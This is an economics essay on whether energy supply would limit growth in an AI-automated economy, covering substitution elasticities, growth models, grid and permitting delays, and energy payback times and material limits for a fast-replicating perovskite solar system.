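The same reasoning applies to an input such as energy. In a competitive market, firms buy energy until the last dollar's worth adds only a dollar of output. If $p$ is the price of energy, $E$ the amount used and $Y$ the value of output, then $p = \partial Y/\partial E$, and the percentage change in output for each 1% change in energy is

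$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial E}\cdot\frac{E}{Y} = \frac{pE}{Y} = s$$

where $s$ is energy's share of all costs. If $s$ is 5%, a 1% loss of energy lowers output by only 0.05%.

The economist David Baqaee explains in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) that, for small changes in a perfectly competitive economy, a producer's importance depends only on its sales as a share of GDP. It makes no difference how many industries depend on the producer or how easily its customers could switch to something else. By this measure, the whole US electricity industry is as important as Walmart, since each has sales of about 3% of GDP.

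Closing every power station would stop most of the economy, whereas Walmart's customers would shop elsewhere if it closed. The cost-share argument fails for large changes because the share itself changes. Walmart's share would shrink as its customers left, but when electricity becomes scarce, its price rises by a larger percentage than its use falls, so its share of costs goes up. Each further 1% lost then does more damage than the last, so an unexpected shortage of electricity does more harm than an equally large surplus does good.

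Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated damage the 1970s oil shocks did to world output. In one of their simulations, a large setback in oil and gas reduced GDP more than a similar setback in any other industry, including bigger ones, according to Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017). The damage also depends on how quickly workers and equipment can move between industries, so general-purpose robots that could change jobs overnight might reduce it.

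### A hundred times the labour, twice the energy

A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution shows how much a large imbalance matters. With two inputs, output relative to its starting level is

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[(1-s)\left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + s\left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $L$ is AI labour together with the robots and other machines it uses, $E$ is energy, $s$ is energy's initial share of costs, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

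Suppose $s$ is 5%, AI labour grows 100-fold and energy only doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponents equal −1, so

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \frac{1}{\frac{0.95}{100} + \frac{0.05}{2}} = \frac{1}{0.0095 + 0.025} \approx 29$$

Energy accounts for 0.025 of the 0.0345 in the denominator, so its share of costs has risen from 5% to 72%. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Energy's share of costs | Price of energy relative to output |
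|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 times higher | 5% | 41 times higher |
| 0.65 | 56 times | 30% | 170 times |
| 0.5 | 29 times | 72% | 210 times |
| 0.1 | 2.8 times | almost 100% | 28 times |
| 0 (no substitution) | 2 times | 100% | 20 times |

Energy stays a minor cost only in the top row. With no substitution, 98 of every 100 AI workers have no energy to run on and add nothing, so owners of energy receive all the income.

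An elasticity below 1 also puts a ceiling on output. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise it above

$$\frac{Y_{max}}{Y_0} = \frac{E}{E_0}\,s^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If the energy supply doubles and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can grow to at most 40 times its starting level. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

Better efficiency has the same effect as more energy. If machines needed a tenth as much energy for the same work, the doubled supply would have the same effect as a 20-fold increase without the efficiency gain. Output would then rise 83-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, and 20-fold with no substitution.

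The assumption that energy only doubles is harder to defend than any of these elasticities. At 210 times today's price, a kilowatt-hour that now costs 6 cents would cost $12.60, and a $1,000 set of solar panels producing 5 kWh a day would earn back its price in 16 days. Robot owners would use their robots to make solar panels, and the energy supply would stop at double only if something like a shortage of materials or land, or a lack of permission, prevented them from making more.

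### How easily can other inputs replace energy?

American data suggest that almost nothing can replace energy in the short run, but that people find ways to use less of it over decades. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, studied US fossil fuel use since 1949. Fuel's share of output rose and fell almost exactly with its price. If firms had cut fuel use in proportion to each price rise, the share would have stayed constant. They hardly cut it at all within a year, so the best estimate of the short-run elasticity is close to zero.

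The response over longer periods was much larger. Energy-saving technology had barely improved for decades before the oil shocks of the 1970s, but improved rapidly afterwards. Productivity growth for labour and machinery slowed in the same period, which suggests that research effort shifted towards saving energy. Hassler and colleagues estimate that when fuel makes up 7% of costs, giving up 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth in the productivity of labour and machinery adds about 1.3 points to the yearly growth of energy efficiency.

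In their model, fossil fuel's share settles at around 7% in the long run, while consumption grows by about 1.9% a year. Without research into saving energy, the share would approach 100%. The model leaves out new sources of energy, which should improve the outlook. It also assumes a fixed total amount of research, whereas AI could increase it. A global version in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) also combines low substitution in the short run with much higher substitution later.

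Casey (2019) captures the same pattern with a putty-clay model, in which a designer can choose how much energy a new furnace will need, but its owner can't change this much after it is built. Energy use per unit of output therefore falls only as new equipment replaces old. This would happen quickly in an automated economy. If the stock of machines doubled every year, at least half of them would always be less than a year old. But new designs can't use less energy than the physical minimum, and some heavy industries are already close to it.

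Estimates for periods between one year and several decades are intermediate. Hassler and colleagues cite climate-economy models that use elasticities of 0.4 to 0.5 over five to ten years. David Stern, an energy economist who has written several reviews of this research, concludes that energy strongly limits growth when it is scarce but has much less effect when it is abundant. Stern and Astrid Kander fitted a production function of the kind above to 200 years of Swedish data and estimated an elasticity of about 0.65. They found that the growing energy supply was a major cause of Swedish growth, especially before 1950.

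None of these economies went through a change as large as the worked case's 50-fold rise in the ratio of labour to energy. The elasticity could fall as that ratio rises, because firms would use up the easy ways of saving energy first.

Some researchers believe that even small changes in energy use affect output far more than energy's share of costs implies. The physicist Reiner Kümmel fitted production functions to data from Germany, Japan and the United States, and typically found that 1% more energy raised output by a third to a half of a percent, or more. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr measured "useful work", the energy that moves, heats or lights things after conversion losses. They treated it as an input and reproduced US growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s with almost none of the unexplained technical progress that standard models require.

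In the worked case with an elasticity of 1, raising energy's weight from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the growth in output from 82-fold to 14-fold. But a weight of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with how firms behave. If energy makes up 5% of costs and 1% more of it raises output by 0.5%, then each extra dollar spent on energy produces ten dollars of output, and firms should be buying far more. Kümmel answers that a machine can use only so much energy, so a firm that wanted to use more would also have to buy machines. That is true, but then part of the extra output should be attributed to the machines.

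It is also hard to tell whether energy caused growth or growth caused energy use, because output, machinery and energy use all rose together for most of the twentieth century. The useful-work measure rises when engines and power stations improve, so Ayres and Warr's energy figures include some of the technical progress they seem to do without. An input's effect on output can differ from its cost share because real markets aren't perfectly competitive, but a tenfold difference is implausible for something nearly every firm buys.

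### Energy in models of AI-driven growth

Most models of AI-driven growth leave energy out or let its supply grow freely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates investment in AI, the automation of work and the growth that follows. Its production function is

$$Y = A\,T^{\,1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

where $A$ is a constant level of productivity, $T$ is the labour of people and AI, $K$ is physical capital, and $F$ is anything in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources. The weight $\mu$ is zero by default, so fixed resources place no limit on output. Users can raise it to 0.3, but this form of equation keeps the elasticity between $F$ and the other inputs at 1. If $T$ and $K$ both grew 100-fold, output would still grow 25-fold, and there would be no ceiling.

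Energy appears in *GATE* only through a cap on computing of 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Chips near the CMOS efficiency limit could perform that many with 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 1,600 TW for computers alone. That is 80 times the world's present energy use, so the cap has no practical effect for a long time. The cap also limits operations instead of energy, so with chips as inefficient as those in the 12 kW server discussed earlier, reaching it would take over ten times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

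The model makes it increasingly expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly but has no separate cost for expanding the power supply. Epoch AI acknowledges that a version with faster technological progress would probably need limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

Erdil and Besiroglu think energy or land is unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year. They estimate that sunlight could supply about 1,000 times as much energy as the world uses, and that people could build on about 100 times as much land as they do now. Even if energy and land use had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow 100-fold, which would take nearly 18 years at 30% a year. Their figure for world energy use is about twice the 20 TW used here, so the room for growth in energy use is larger than they estimate. But their comparison is between present use and what is eventually available, so it doesn't show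 how quickly people could build the equipment to collect that energy.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up roughly 30-fold since the start of farming, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, the slow growth of population. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up a further tenfold. They consider the real chance substantially lower.

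In their model of research-driven growth, growth keeps accelerating only if the inputs that people can multiply, such as machines and AI workers, have a combined weight of at least 0.68. Inputs in fixed supply can have a weight of up to 0.32. Energy at 5% of costs is far below that limit, but in the worked case with an elasticity of 0.5, its share passes 32% once AI labour has grown about 18-fold. If energy supply could not grow beyond double, growth would stop accelerating at around that point.

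The recent work on bottlenecks and weak links studies how tasks, rather than resources, limit growth. Energy could be a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense. In Restrepo's model, growth follows computing power, so a shortage of electricity for chips would slow the whole economy. Neither model predicts whether such a shortage will occur.

Binder's input-output model allows energy to be both essential and expandable. Every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so nothing can replace energy, but the energy industry can grow like any other. To see how much energy slows growth, Binder set the energy needs of every industry to zero. The maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5. Industries such as steel and machine tools then set the pace. (The starting rate is higher than the 0.79 given earlier partly because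 this version removes buildings and equipment that exist only to serve human workers.)

Even with no substitution, energy need not be the main limit on growth if the industry that supplies it can reproduce quickly. But this result depends on fossil fuels. If present-day solar panels supply the energy instead, the same model gives a maximum growth rate of only 0.48 a year. Making energy free should then roughly triple that rate, so energy is the most important single constraint.

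### Lasting limits and delays

A lasting limit caps how much energy the economy can ever use, while a delay only postpones an increase. Both can leave AI short of power. Cheap labour and high prices would shorten many delays, but they would not remove a physical limit.

Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the cost of AI would eventually converge to the cost of energy, according to City Journal. That could happen without an energy shortage. Electricity is roughly a tenth of the cost of delivering AI today. If everything else became ten times cheaper and the price of electricity stayed the same, electricity's share of the cost would rise to 53%, but AI would cost less than a fifth of what it does now.

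City Journal also claims that every $100 billion spent on new data centres leads to about $100 billion of spending on power over ten years. This estimate is probably too high. The one-gigawatt data centre described earlier would use about $37 billion of electricity over ten years for every $100 billion it cost to build. The claim would be closer to the truth if the $100 billion covered only buildings and power equipment, not chips.

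The same data centre shows how electricity can hold up a project even when it is a small part of the cost. If the owner writes off the $35 billion construction cost evenly over five years, each year that the finished centre stands idle wastes $7 billion. Paying twice the normal price for electricity for all five years would add only $6.5 billion, so the owner should accept very expensive power rather than wait a year for cheap power.

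Elon Musk's company xAI ran its first data centre in Memphis partly on gas turbines mounted on trailers while it waited for more grid power, and local campaigners objected that many of the turbines had no air-pollution permits. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in.

Demand has grown much faster than the power industry usually expands. City Journal reports that the United States added nearly 7,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, about twice as much as in 2023. The IEA estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It also estimated that delays threatened around a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

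Connecting new power stations is slow too. The typical US power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Gas turbines are also scarce. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026.

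Waits like these are a much bigger problem when growth is fast. A company whose power needs grow by 3% a year and that waits four years for a connection has to apply for 13% more power than it uses now. If its needs double every year, it has to apply for 16 times as much, and pay for much of the equipment long before it earns anything from it. A forecast that is too high would leave the company with power stations nobody needs, which is one reason manufacturers are cautious about adding capacity.

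Robots could speed up the building of turbines, transformers and power lines, and of the factories that make them. Robots would do less to shorten delays from planning rules, public hearings and land disputes. If every doubling of the world's energy supply had to wait for a two-year round of permits, going from 20 TW to 100 TW would take at least 4.6 years, and reaching 1,000 TW would take about 11, however quickly robots could build. Permits would limit energy use permanently only if governments stopped granting them.

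## How quickly could an energy system build a copy of itself?

An energy industry can grow only as fast as its power stations produce the energy needed to build more of them. Today's solar plants take roughly a year to produce as much energy as it took to build them. In June 2026 Binder published a solar design that would take about ten days. Including the energy for its factories, the system could double in about two weeks. Nobody has built such a system, but even if the energy figures are ten times too low, it could double faster than the rest of an automated economy using present production methods.

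### Payback time and growth

The energy payback time $T$ of an energy system is its embodied energy divided by the power it delivers. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If all of its output goes into making more panels, the stock grows by a tenth of its size each day. No stock of panels can grow faster than that, however cheap everything else is:

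$$g \leq \frac{1}{T} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{doubling time} \geq 0.693\,T$$

If a solar panel takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, the stock of panels takes at least 6.9 days to double. Doubling can take less than ten days because new panels immediately start supplying energy to build more.

Published payback times for current technology vary widely. The first six rows of this table come from RenewEconomy's *Dispelling myth of energy payback of renewable energy systems*, which collects studies from 2008 to 2013. Binder calculated the last row from US input-output tables.

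| Energy source | Payback time | Shortest doubling time | Energy counted as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large wind turbines | 0.25–0.75 years | 2–6 months | Not stated |
| Solar panels | 0.5–1.8 years | 4–15 months | Not stated, probably primary |
| Coal | 1–2 years | 8–17 months | Not stated |
| Solar thermal | 2 years | 1.4 years | Not stated |
| Nuclear, high-grade uranium | 6.5 years | 4.5 years | Not stated |
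| Nuclear, low-grade uranium | 14 years | 9.7 years | Not stated |
| Solar plants in an all-electric economy | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | Delivered electricity |

A solar panel's energy payback time can differ threefold depending on how its output is counted. Suppose a panel takes 3,000 kWh of fuel to make and generates 1,000 kWh of electricity a year. If the output is the electricity delivered, the payback time is three years. Most life-cycle studies instead count the fuel a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. That is about 3,000 kWh a year, which reduces the payback time to about one year.

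Delivered energy is the better measure for a system that has to build its own copy, because fuel saved elsewhere can't power its factory. But if the 3,000 kWh of fuel was used to generate 1,000 kWh of electricity for the panel factory, the panel only has to replace that electricity, so the estimate of one year is correct.

The nuclear figures are a poor guide to growth for a different reason. They depend on the grade of uranium ore, so they must include energy spent on fuel. A reactor needs most of its fuel long after it starts running, so the figures overstate the energy needed before startup.

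Researchers also disagree about which sources return the most energy over their lifetimes. Weissbach counted output without converting it to primary energy, included pumped storage for wind and solar, and found that nuclear, hydro, coal and gas had about ten times the energy return of wind and solar. The University of Leeds paper *Renewable energy systems return more net energy to society than fossil fuels* ranks fossil fuels below wind and solar, after subtracting the energy lost when engines and other equipment convert fuel into useful energy.

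Energy systems that return similar multiples of the energy invested in them can grow at very different speeds. A power station that runs for 60 years and has an energy payback time of two years returns 30 times the energy invested in it. Equipment that has a payback time of ten days and wears out after a year returns about 36 times the energy invested, but it could multiply about 70 times faster because its payback time is so much shorter.

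Payback time also affects how much energy an economy needs. If output doubles every 2.2 years, solar plants with a 1.6-year payback would have to use about half their electricity to build more solar plants. With Binder's design, growth and replacement together would take under 4%.

### Why materials need energy

Most metals occur in nature bound to oxygen or sulphur. Separating iron from oxygen takes at least as much energy as becomes available when the two recombine as rust. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy of the materials. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, so no technology can avoid it for a given starting material and product.

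| Material | Typical energy now (megajoules per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |

These figures for present methods count primary energy, which makes the room for improvement look larger than it is. A smelter uses 15,000 kWh of electricity per tonne of aluminium, or 54 megajoules per kilogram, which is less than twice the minimum.

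The minimum energy needed to make copper is below zero because copper's usual ore contains sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. Miners still have to dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, which uses much of the energy that goes into making copper. Some processes that use far more than their minimum energy have also been hard to improve. For example, every attempt to replace the energy-intensive method of making titanium has failed.

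Better chemistry could therefore reduce the energy needed to build Binder's system by only about a factor of three. Using less material can save much more, since a plastic sheet can be a hundred times thinner than a pane of glass.

### A disposable solar farm

Today's solar panels contain glass and metal so that they can survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's design lasts one year, because in an economy that doubles every few months, equipment only has to work long enough to supply the energy to build its successors.

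The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, turn sunlight into electricity. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through.

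A sunny site receives about 200 W per square metre, averaged over day and night. At 25% efficiency, and with a fifth of the output lost to heat, dust and wiring, the film delivers

$$200 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 40 \text{ W per square metre}$$

Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules, which the film produces in 1.2 days. About half of that energy goes into the plastic, 30% into the thin aluminium-oxide coatings that keep out moisture, and only 7% into the perovskites.

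Building the transmission line takes more energy than making the panels. A 1,000 km line needs 2.9 kg of aluminium wire and 13 kg of steel towers for every kilowatt it carries, which together weigh about four times as much as the panels that supply that kilowatt. Binder chose aluminium because bare aluminium wires can hang safely from towers, although sodium would conduct slightly more electricity per unit of energy used to make it.

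The design stores energy in iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. Most batteries take many times more energy to make than they can hold, because producing their materials means rearranging the same kind of chemical bonds that store the energy. Iron ore needs almost no processing, so making these batteries takes only 3.8 joules for every joule they can deliver. However, they return only about 55% of the electricity used to charge them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries.

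Binder's figures for a system with storage and a 1,000 km line break down as follows:

| Part | Payback with present processes | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Storage | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| **Total** | **10.4 days** | **3.4 days** |

The panels take 1.8 days here instead of 1.2 because the system needs more of them to make up for the energy lost in the batteries and the line.

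Removing the batteries would lengthen the payback time to 12.3 days, because the line would carry nothing at night and a surge at noon, and so would need about two and a half times as much wire. Over short distances, the batteries take more energy to make than they save. A system with no batteries and no long line has a payback time of 1.7 days, but its factories have to stop every evening.

### Adding the factories

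The ten-day figure includes the energy used directly to make the system, such as the electricity for smelting its aluminium, but not the energy needed to build the smelter.

Today this omission hardly matters, because a smelter's embodied energy is spread over decades of production. But if a stock of equipment grows at a rate $g$, its average age is only $1/g$. At 5% a day, the average smelter is 20 days old, so its embodied energy has been spread over little production.

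Binder estimated a break-even time for each of 36 processes, meaning how long a plant must run before it has used as much energy as went into building it. An aluminium smelting pot embodies 2.6 terajoules and makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which carry 62 terajoules. It breaks even after about 16 days. Multiplying each process's contribution to the direct payback time by its break-even time, and adding up the results, gives a capital term $b$. With $a$ for the direct payback time, the total payback time is $a + bg$, and setting the growth rate to its maximum gives

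$$g = \frac{1}{a + bg} \qquad\text{or}\qquad ag + bg^2 = 1$$

For the 1,000 km system with storage, $a$ is 10.4 days and $b$ is 154 days². The solution is

$$g = \frac{-10.4 + \sqrt{10.4^2 + 4 \times 154}}{2 \times 154} \approx 0.054 \text{ per day}$$

which means doubling in 13 days. Without the factories it would take 7.2 days. Aluminium smelting accounts for 30% of $b$, transmission towers for 19%, and factories for power electronics for 11%.

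Binder compared the ten processes that add most to $b$ with their present-day equivalents. Seven use plants that embody up to six times less energy than today's for the same work, and the lorries embody 19 times less because they run around the clock. The machines that install the solar farm and the plant that makes the batteries' catalyst embody more than their present-day equivalents. When he used the factories and supply chains of the 2017 US economy instead, the doubling time rose to 32 days. This is a useful check because it doesn't rely on his factory designs.

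### The cost of waiting

Energy spent on a panel that starts working next week could have gone into one that starts working tomorrow. In an economy growing at a rate $g$, energy spent $L$ days before a system starts therefore counts for $e^{gL}$ times as much as energy spent on the day it starts. At a growth rate of 0.054 per day, a ten-day wait multiplies the energy by 1.7.

With every factory on one site, the energy for the solar system waits only two or three days on average, and much of that is time spent laying out the equipment and waiting for sunrise. Refining copper takes a week, but so little of the system's energy goes into copper that this has almost no effect. New factories take two to three weeks to build, and up to five for aluminium pots and porcelain kilns, which crack if workers heat them too quickly. These delays lengthen the doubling times as follows:

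| Design | Direct payback | Doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long line, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| No long line, storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |

Transport adds further delay, because materials typically move two or three times between the mine and the finished solar farm. Binder finds that even if every move took 12 days, all four designs would double in about a month or less.

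Real projects wait much longer. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives seven to ten years or more for high-voltage lines in the United States, and two to four years for large transformers. A simple way to see the effect is to multiply the left side of the growth equation by $e^{gL}$, as if all the energy for the system and its factories had to be spent $L$ days before any power arrived:

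| Wait before first power | Shortest doubling time, 1,000 km system with storage |
|---|---|
| None | 13 days |
| 30 days | 24 days |
| 6 months | 2 months |
| 2 years | 5.4 months |
| 7 years | 1.2 years |

The last row would require planners to start building about 60 times the capacity they already had running, seven years before it was needed. The row is too pessimistic in one respect, because most of a seven-year wait for a power line is spent on permits and lawsuits, which use hardly any energy. Permits can still delay growth directly.

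### How much could the estimate be wrong?

Binder used Anthropic's Claude models to help draw up the parts lists, size the factories and estimate how long each would take to build. A missing layer or an undersized furnace would be easy to overlook in lists this long. But the system would still grow quickly even if the estimates were far off. If every part took ten times as much energy, the doubling time without delays would rise from 13 to 81 days. If the factories also took ten times as long to break even, it would rise to about 130 days. Both are faster than the roughly 5.5 months that an economy using present production methods would take to double if energy were completely free, as the previous section explained.

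Perovskites are a bigger practical risk, because they break down easily, especially in moisture. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, and Binder expects 22–25% for full panels, so his 25% is at the top of that range. At 15% efficiency, the panels' share of the payback time would rise from 1.8 to 3 days. A short life would do little harm during the fastest growth. If the film lasted a month instead of a year, the 13-day doubling time would lengthen by less than a day, because most panels would be less than a month old. A short life would matter more in a slower economy, which would have to replace the film every month while growing little.

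The batteries rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year of service. If it fails, replacing it with a simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

The storage figure implies enough battery capacity for about 12 hours, which covers a night but not a run of cloudy days. Each further day of storage adds about 3.8 days to the payback time, so a three-day reserve would raise it from 10 to 22 days. Factories could instead shut down in bad weather, but the contents of a smelting pot can solidify if they cool too far. The staples, at 11 grams per square metre, would also have to hold the film down in a storm.

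Putting factories beside panels in a cloudier place could take less energy than bringing power from a distant desert, as long as winter output didn't fall too far. Halving the sunlight would require more panels and cables, adding at most two to three days to the payback time, while the 1,000 km line adds six.

Land may be the most serious practical obstacle. Going from 10 to 20 TW with this system would require covering about 380,000 square kilometres, the area of Japan. At the maximum growth rate, landowners and governments would have 16 days to make that land available. Some of the elements in the film could also run short, though this depends more on the system's final size than on how fast it grows.

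The calculation leaves out much of the machinery an economy needs to grow. It includes the factories that make power electronics, but not those that make computer chips, robots or machine tools, which have longer supply chains. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first, which would be after about two months at 16 days per doubling. Another reader thought older kinds of chips would be much easier to mass-produce than the most advanced ones. That would help the solar power system, whose converters use ordinary silicon switches, more than the computers that run AI.

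Solar panels would also have to improve a great deal to reach an energy payback time of ten days. *Radical Energy Abundance* reports that the cost of solar electricity has fallen 30–40% with each doubling of production since 1970. If energy payback time fell at the same rate, cutting it from a year to ten days would take seven to ten doublings. The real number could be higher, because costs can fall for reasons that save no energy, such as cheaper labour. Until then, growth would depend on panels like today's, and Binder estimates that an all-electric economy at today's production costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

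### Faster than a solar farm

In online discussions of industrial growth, one commenter argued that solar panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, which rules out much faster doubling. Another replied that duckweed, which also lives on sunlight, can double in a day or two. The fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae double every couple of hours in good conditions.

A cyanobacterium is about a micrometre across and floats in its own raw materials, so it doesn't need staples, weatherproofing or a power line. The light-absorbing layers of Binder's film are also about a micrometre thick in total, and on their own they would take about two hours to produce the energy needed to make them. Nearly all of the film's remaining payback time comes from protecting those layers and from storing and moving the electricity.

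Microbes don't prove that a whole economy could grow as fast as they do, because they don't supply electricity to smelters or support buildings. Very small machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would need batteries and wires subject to the same physical limits, and Binder expects them to take weeks to double too. He can't rule out an energy supply that doubles every few days if the machines do all their work where they collect sunlight.

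## Could solar, fission or fusion supply hundreds of terawatts?

Solar power could supply hundreds of terawatts with equipment that manufacturers largely know how to make. There is enough land, but reaching 100 TW would take about a thousand years at the 2025 pace of building. Fission would need breeder reactors or uranium from seawater to run at that level for more than a few months. Fusion fuel is plentiful, but no fusion power plants exist. Fossil fuels could power the first few doublings of an automated economy, but burning them would do heavy damage to the climate.

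Figures in terawatts are average electrical power unless otherwise noted. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that one terawatt of electricity replaces three terawatts of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines.

### Land for solar power

At the 40 W per square metre worked out earlier for Binder's plastic film, a terawatt needs 25,000 square kilometres of film. Losses in batteries and a 1,000 km power line raise that to about 38,000 square kilometres.

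| Average power | Film alone | With batteries and a long line | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 25,000 km² (Sicily) | 38,000 km² | 0.03% |
| 100 TW | 2.5 million km² (slightly more than Algeria) | 3.8 million km² | 2.6% |
| 1,000 TW | 25 million km² (North America) | 38 million km² | 26% |

Covering all land on Earth with solar film would generate about 6,000 TW, or somewhat less because much of the land is cloudier than a desert. Farms already use 40% of the land, according to *Radical Energy Abundance*, a 2023 essay by the engineer Casey Handmer. So 100 TW is possible without displacing much farming, but 1,000 TW would compete with crops, forests and towns for land.

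These areas assume that film covers the ground completely. Existing solar farms leave gaps between rows of panels, and in sunny parts of the United States they produce about 15 to 20 W per square metre.

### How fast is solar growing?

Counts of the solar capacity added in 2025 range from just over 600 GW in the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) to 690 GW in a report by the agency's solar research programme. Ember counted 647 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. The counts differ partly because some measure the output of the panels and others measure the output of the converters that connect them to the grid.

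All of these are peak figures, which panels reach only in full sun. pv magazine's *Global solar additions hit 690 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2.96 TW of panels in place at the end of 2025 could generate about 3,845 TWh a year. That is an average of 0.44 TW, or 15% of peak. At the same ratio, the 690 GW added in 2025 would average about 0.10 TW. Actual solar generation rose by less, 636 TWh or an average of 0.07 TW, partly because the new panels ran for only part of the year. PV Tech reports that this was still the largest rise Ember had recorded for any energy technology, apart from coal's rebound after the pandemic.

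Reaching 100 TW by adding 0.10 TW a year would take a thousand years. It would take about 35 years if yearly additions kept growing by 15% a year, as they did in 2025, and 17 years if they doubled every two years.

Annual additions of solar capacity are now falling. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, down 14% from its figure of 634 GW for 2025 and the first fall in over a decade. The main cause is a reform in China that makes solar farms sell their electricity at market prices, which are much lower than the prices they received before. Several other large markets have so much solar power at midday that operators have to switch some of it off. The IEA expects additions to recover only to 632 GW by 2030. It forecasts 3.6 TW of new panels between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), which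 would generate about 0.5 TW on average.

In his essay, Handmer expected much faster growth. He put production in 2023 at about 450 GW and growing by 40–50% a year. At that rate, it would have passed 1,200 GW in 2026, more than twice what the IEA expects. In a later interview, he dismissed forecasts that demand was about to level off.

However, the slowdown comes from weak demand, so it is weak evidence of how fast an economy short of power could build solar. Factories made more panels in 2025 than were installed, and they could have made many more, according to Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026). China installed 111 GW in May 2025. Sustained for a year, that pace would add 0.2 TW of average power in China alone. It is probably too high to use as a guide, because developers were rushing to finish projects before the price reform took effect in June.

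### Which materials would run short?

Binder calculated how much of each element his solar power system would need, including cables, converters and batteries. Dividing the world's reserves of an element (the deposits worth mining at present prices) by the amount needed per terawatt gives the power level at which those reserves would run out.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at | Possible replacement |
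|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW | Perovskites without caesium |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW | Iodine from seawater |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW | Silicon panels |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW | Deep-sea deposits, other batteries |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW | Aluminium |
| Lead | 6.1 | 95 | 1,600 TW | Silicon panels |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW | Not needed |

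Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite layers of the solar cells, would run short first, after two or three doublings of today's energy use. The sea contains thousands of times more iodine than the mines do, but extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to find elsewhere, but Binder thinks a design without it should be possible.

Copper is easier to replace. An aluminium wire has about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire that carries the same current, but half the weight, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. Binder argues in his interview with Moorhouse that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth.

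Binder's table is good evidence that the system could be built, but weaker evidence that it could keep running, because the amounts listed are enough to build it only once and the film lasts only a year. Without nearly complete recycling, a 100 TW system would need another 9 million tonnes of iodine the following year. The world now produces roughly 30,000 tonnes annually.

Ordinary silicon panels don't need caesium or iodine, and they last for decades. But most use about 10 milligrams of silver per watt for their contacts. At that rate, supplying 100 TW of average power would take over 6 million tonnes of silver, several times the world's reserves, so manufacturers would have to finish switching to copper.

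### What does steady solar power cost?

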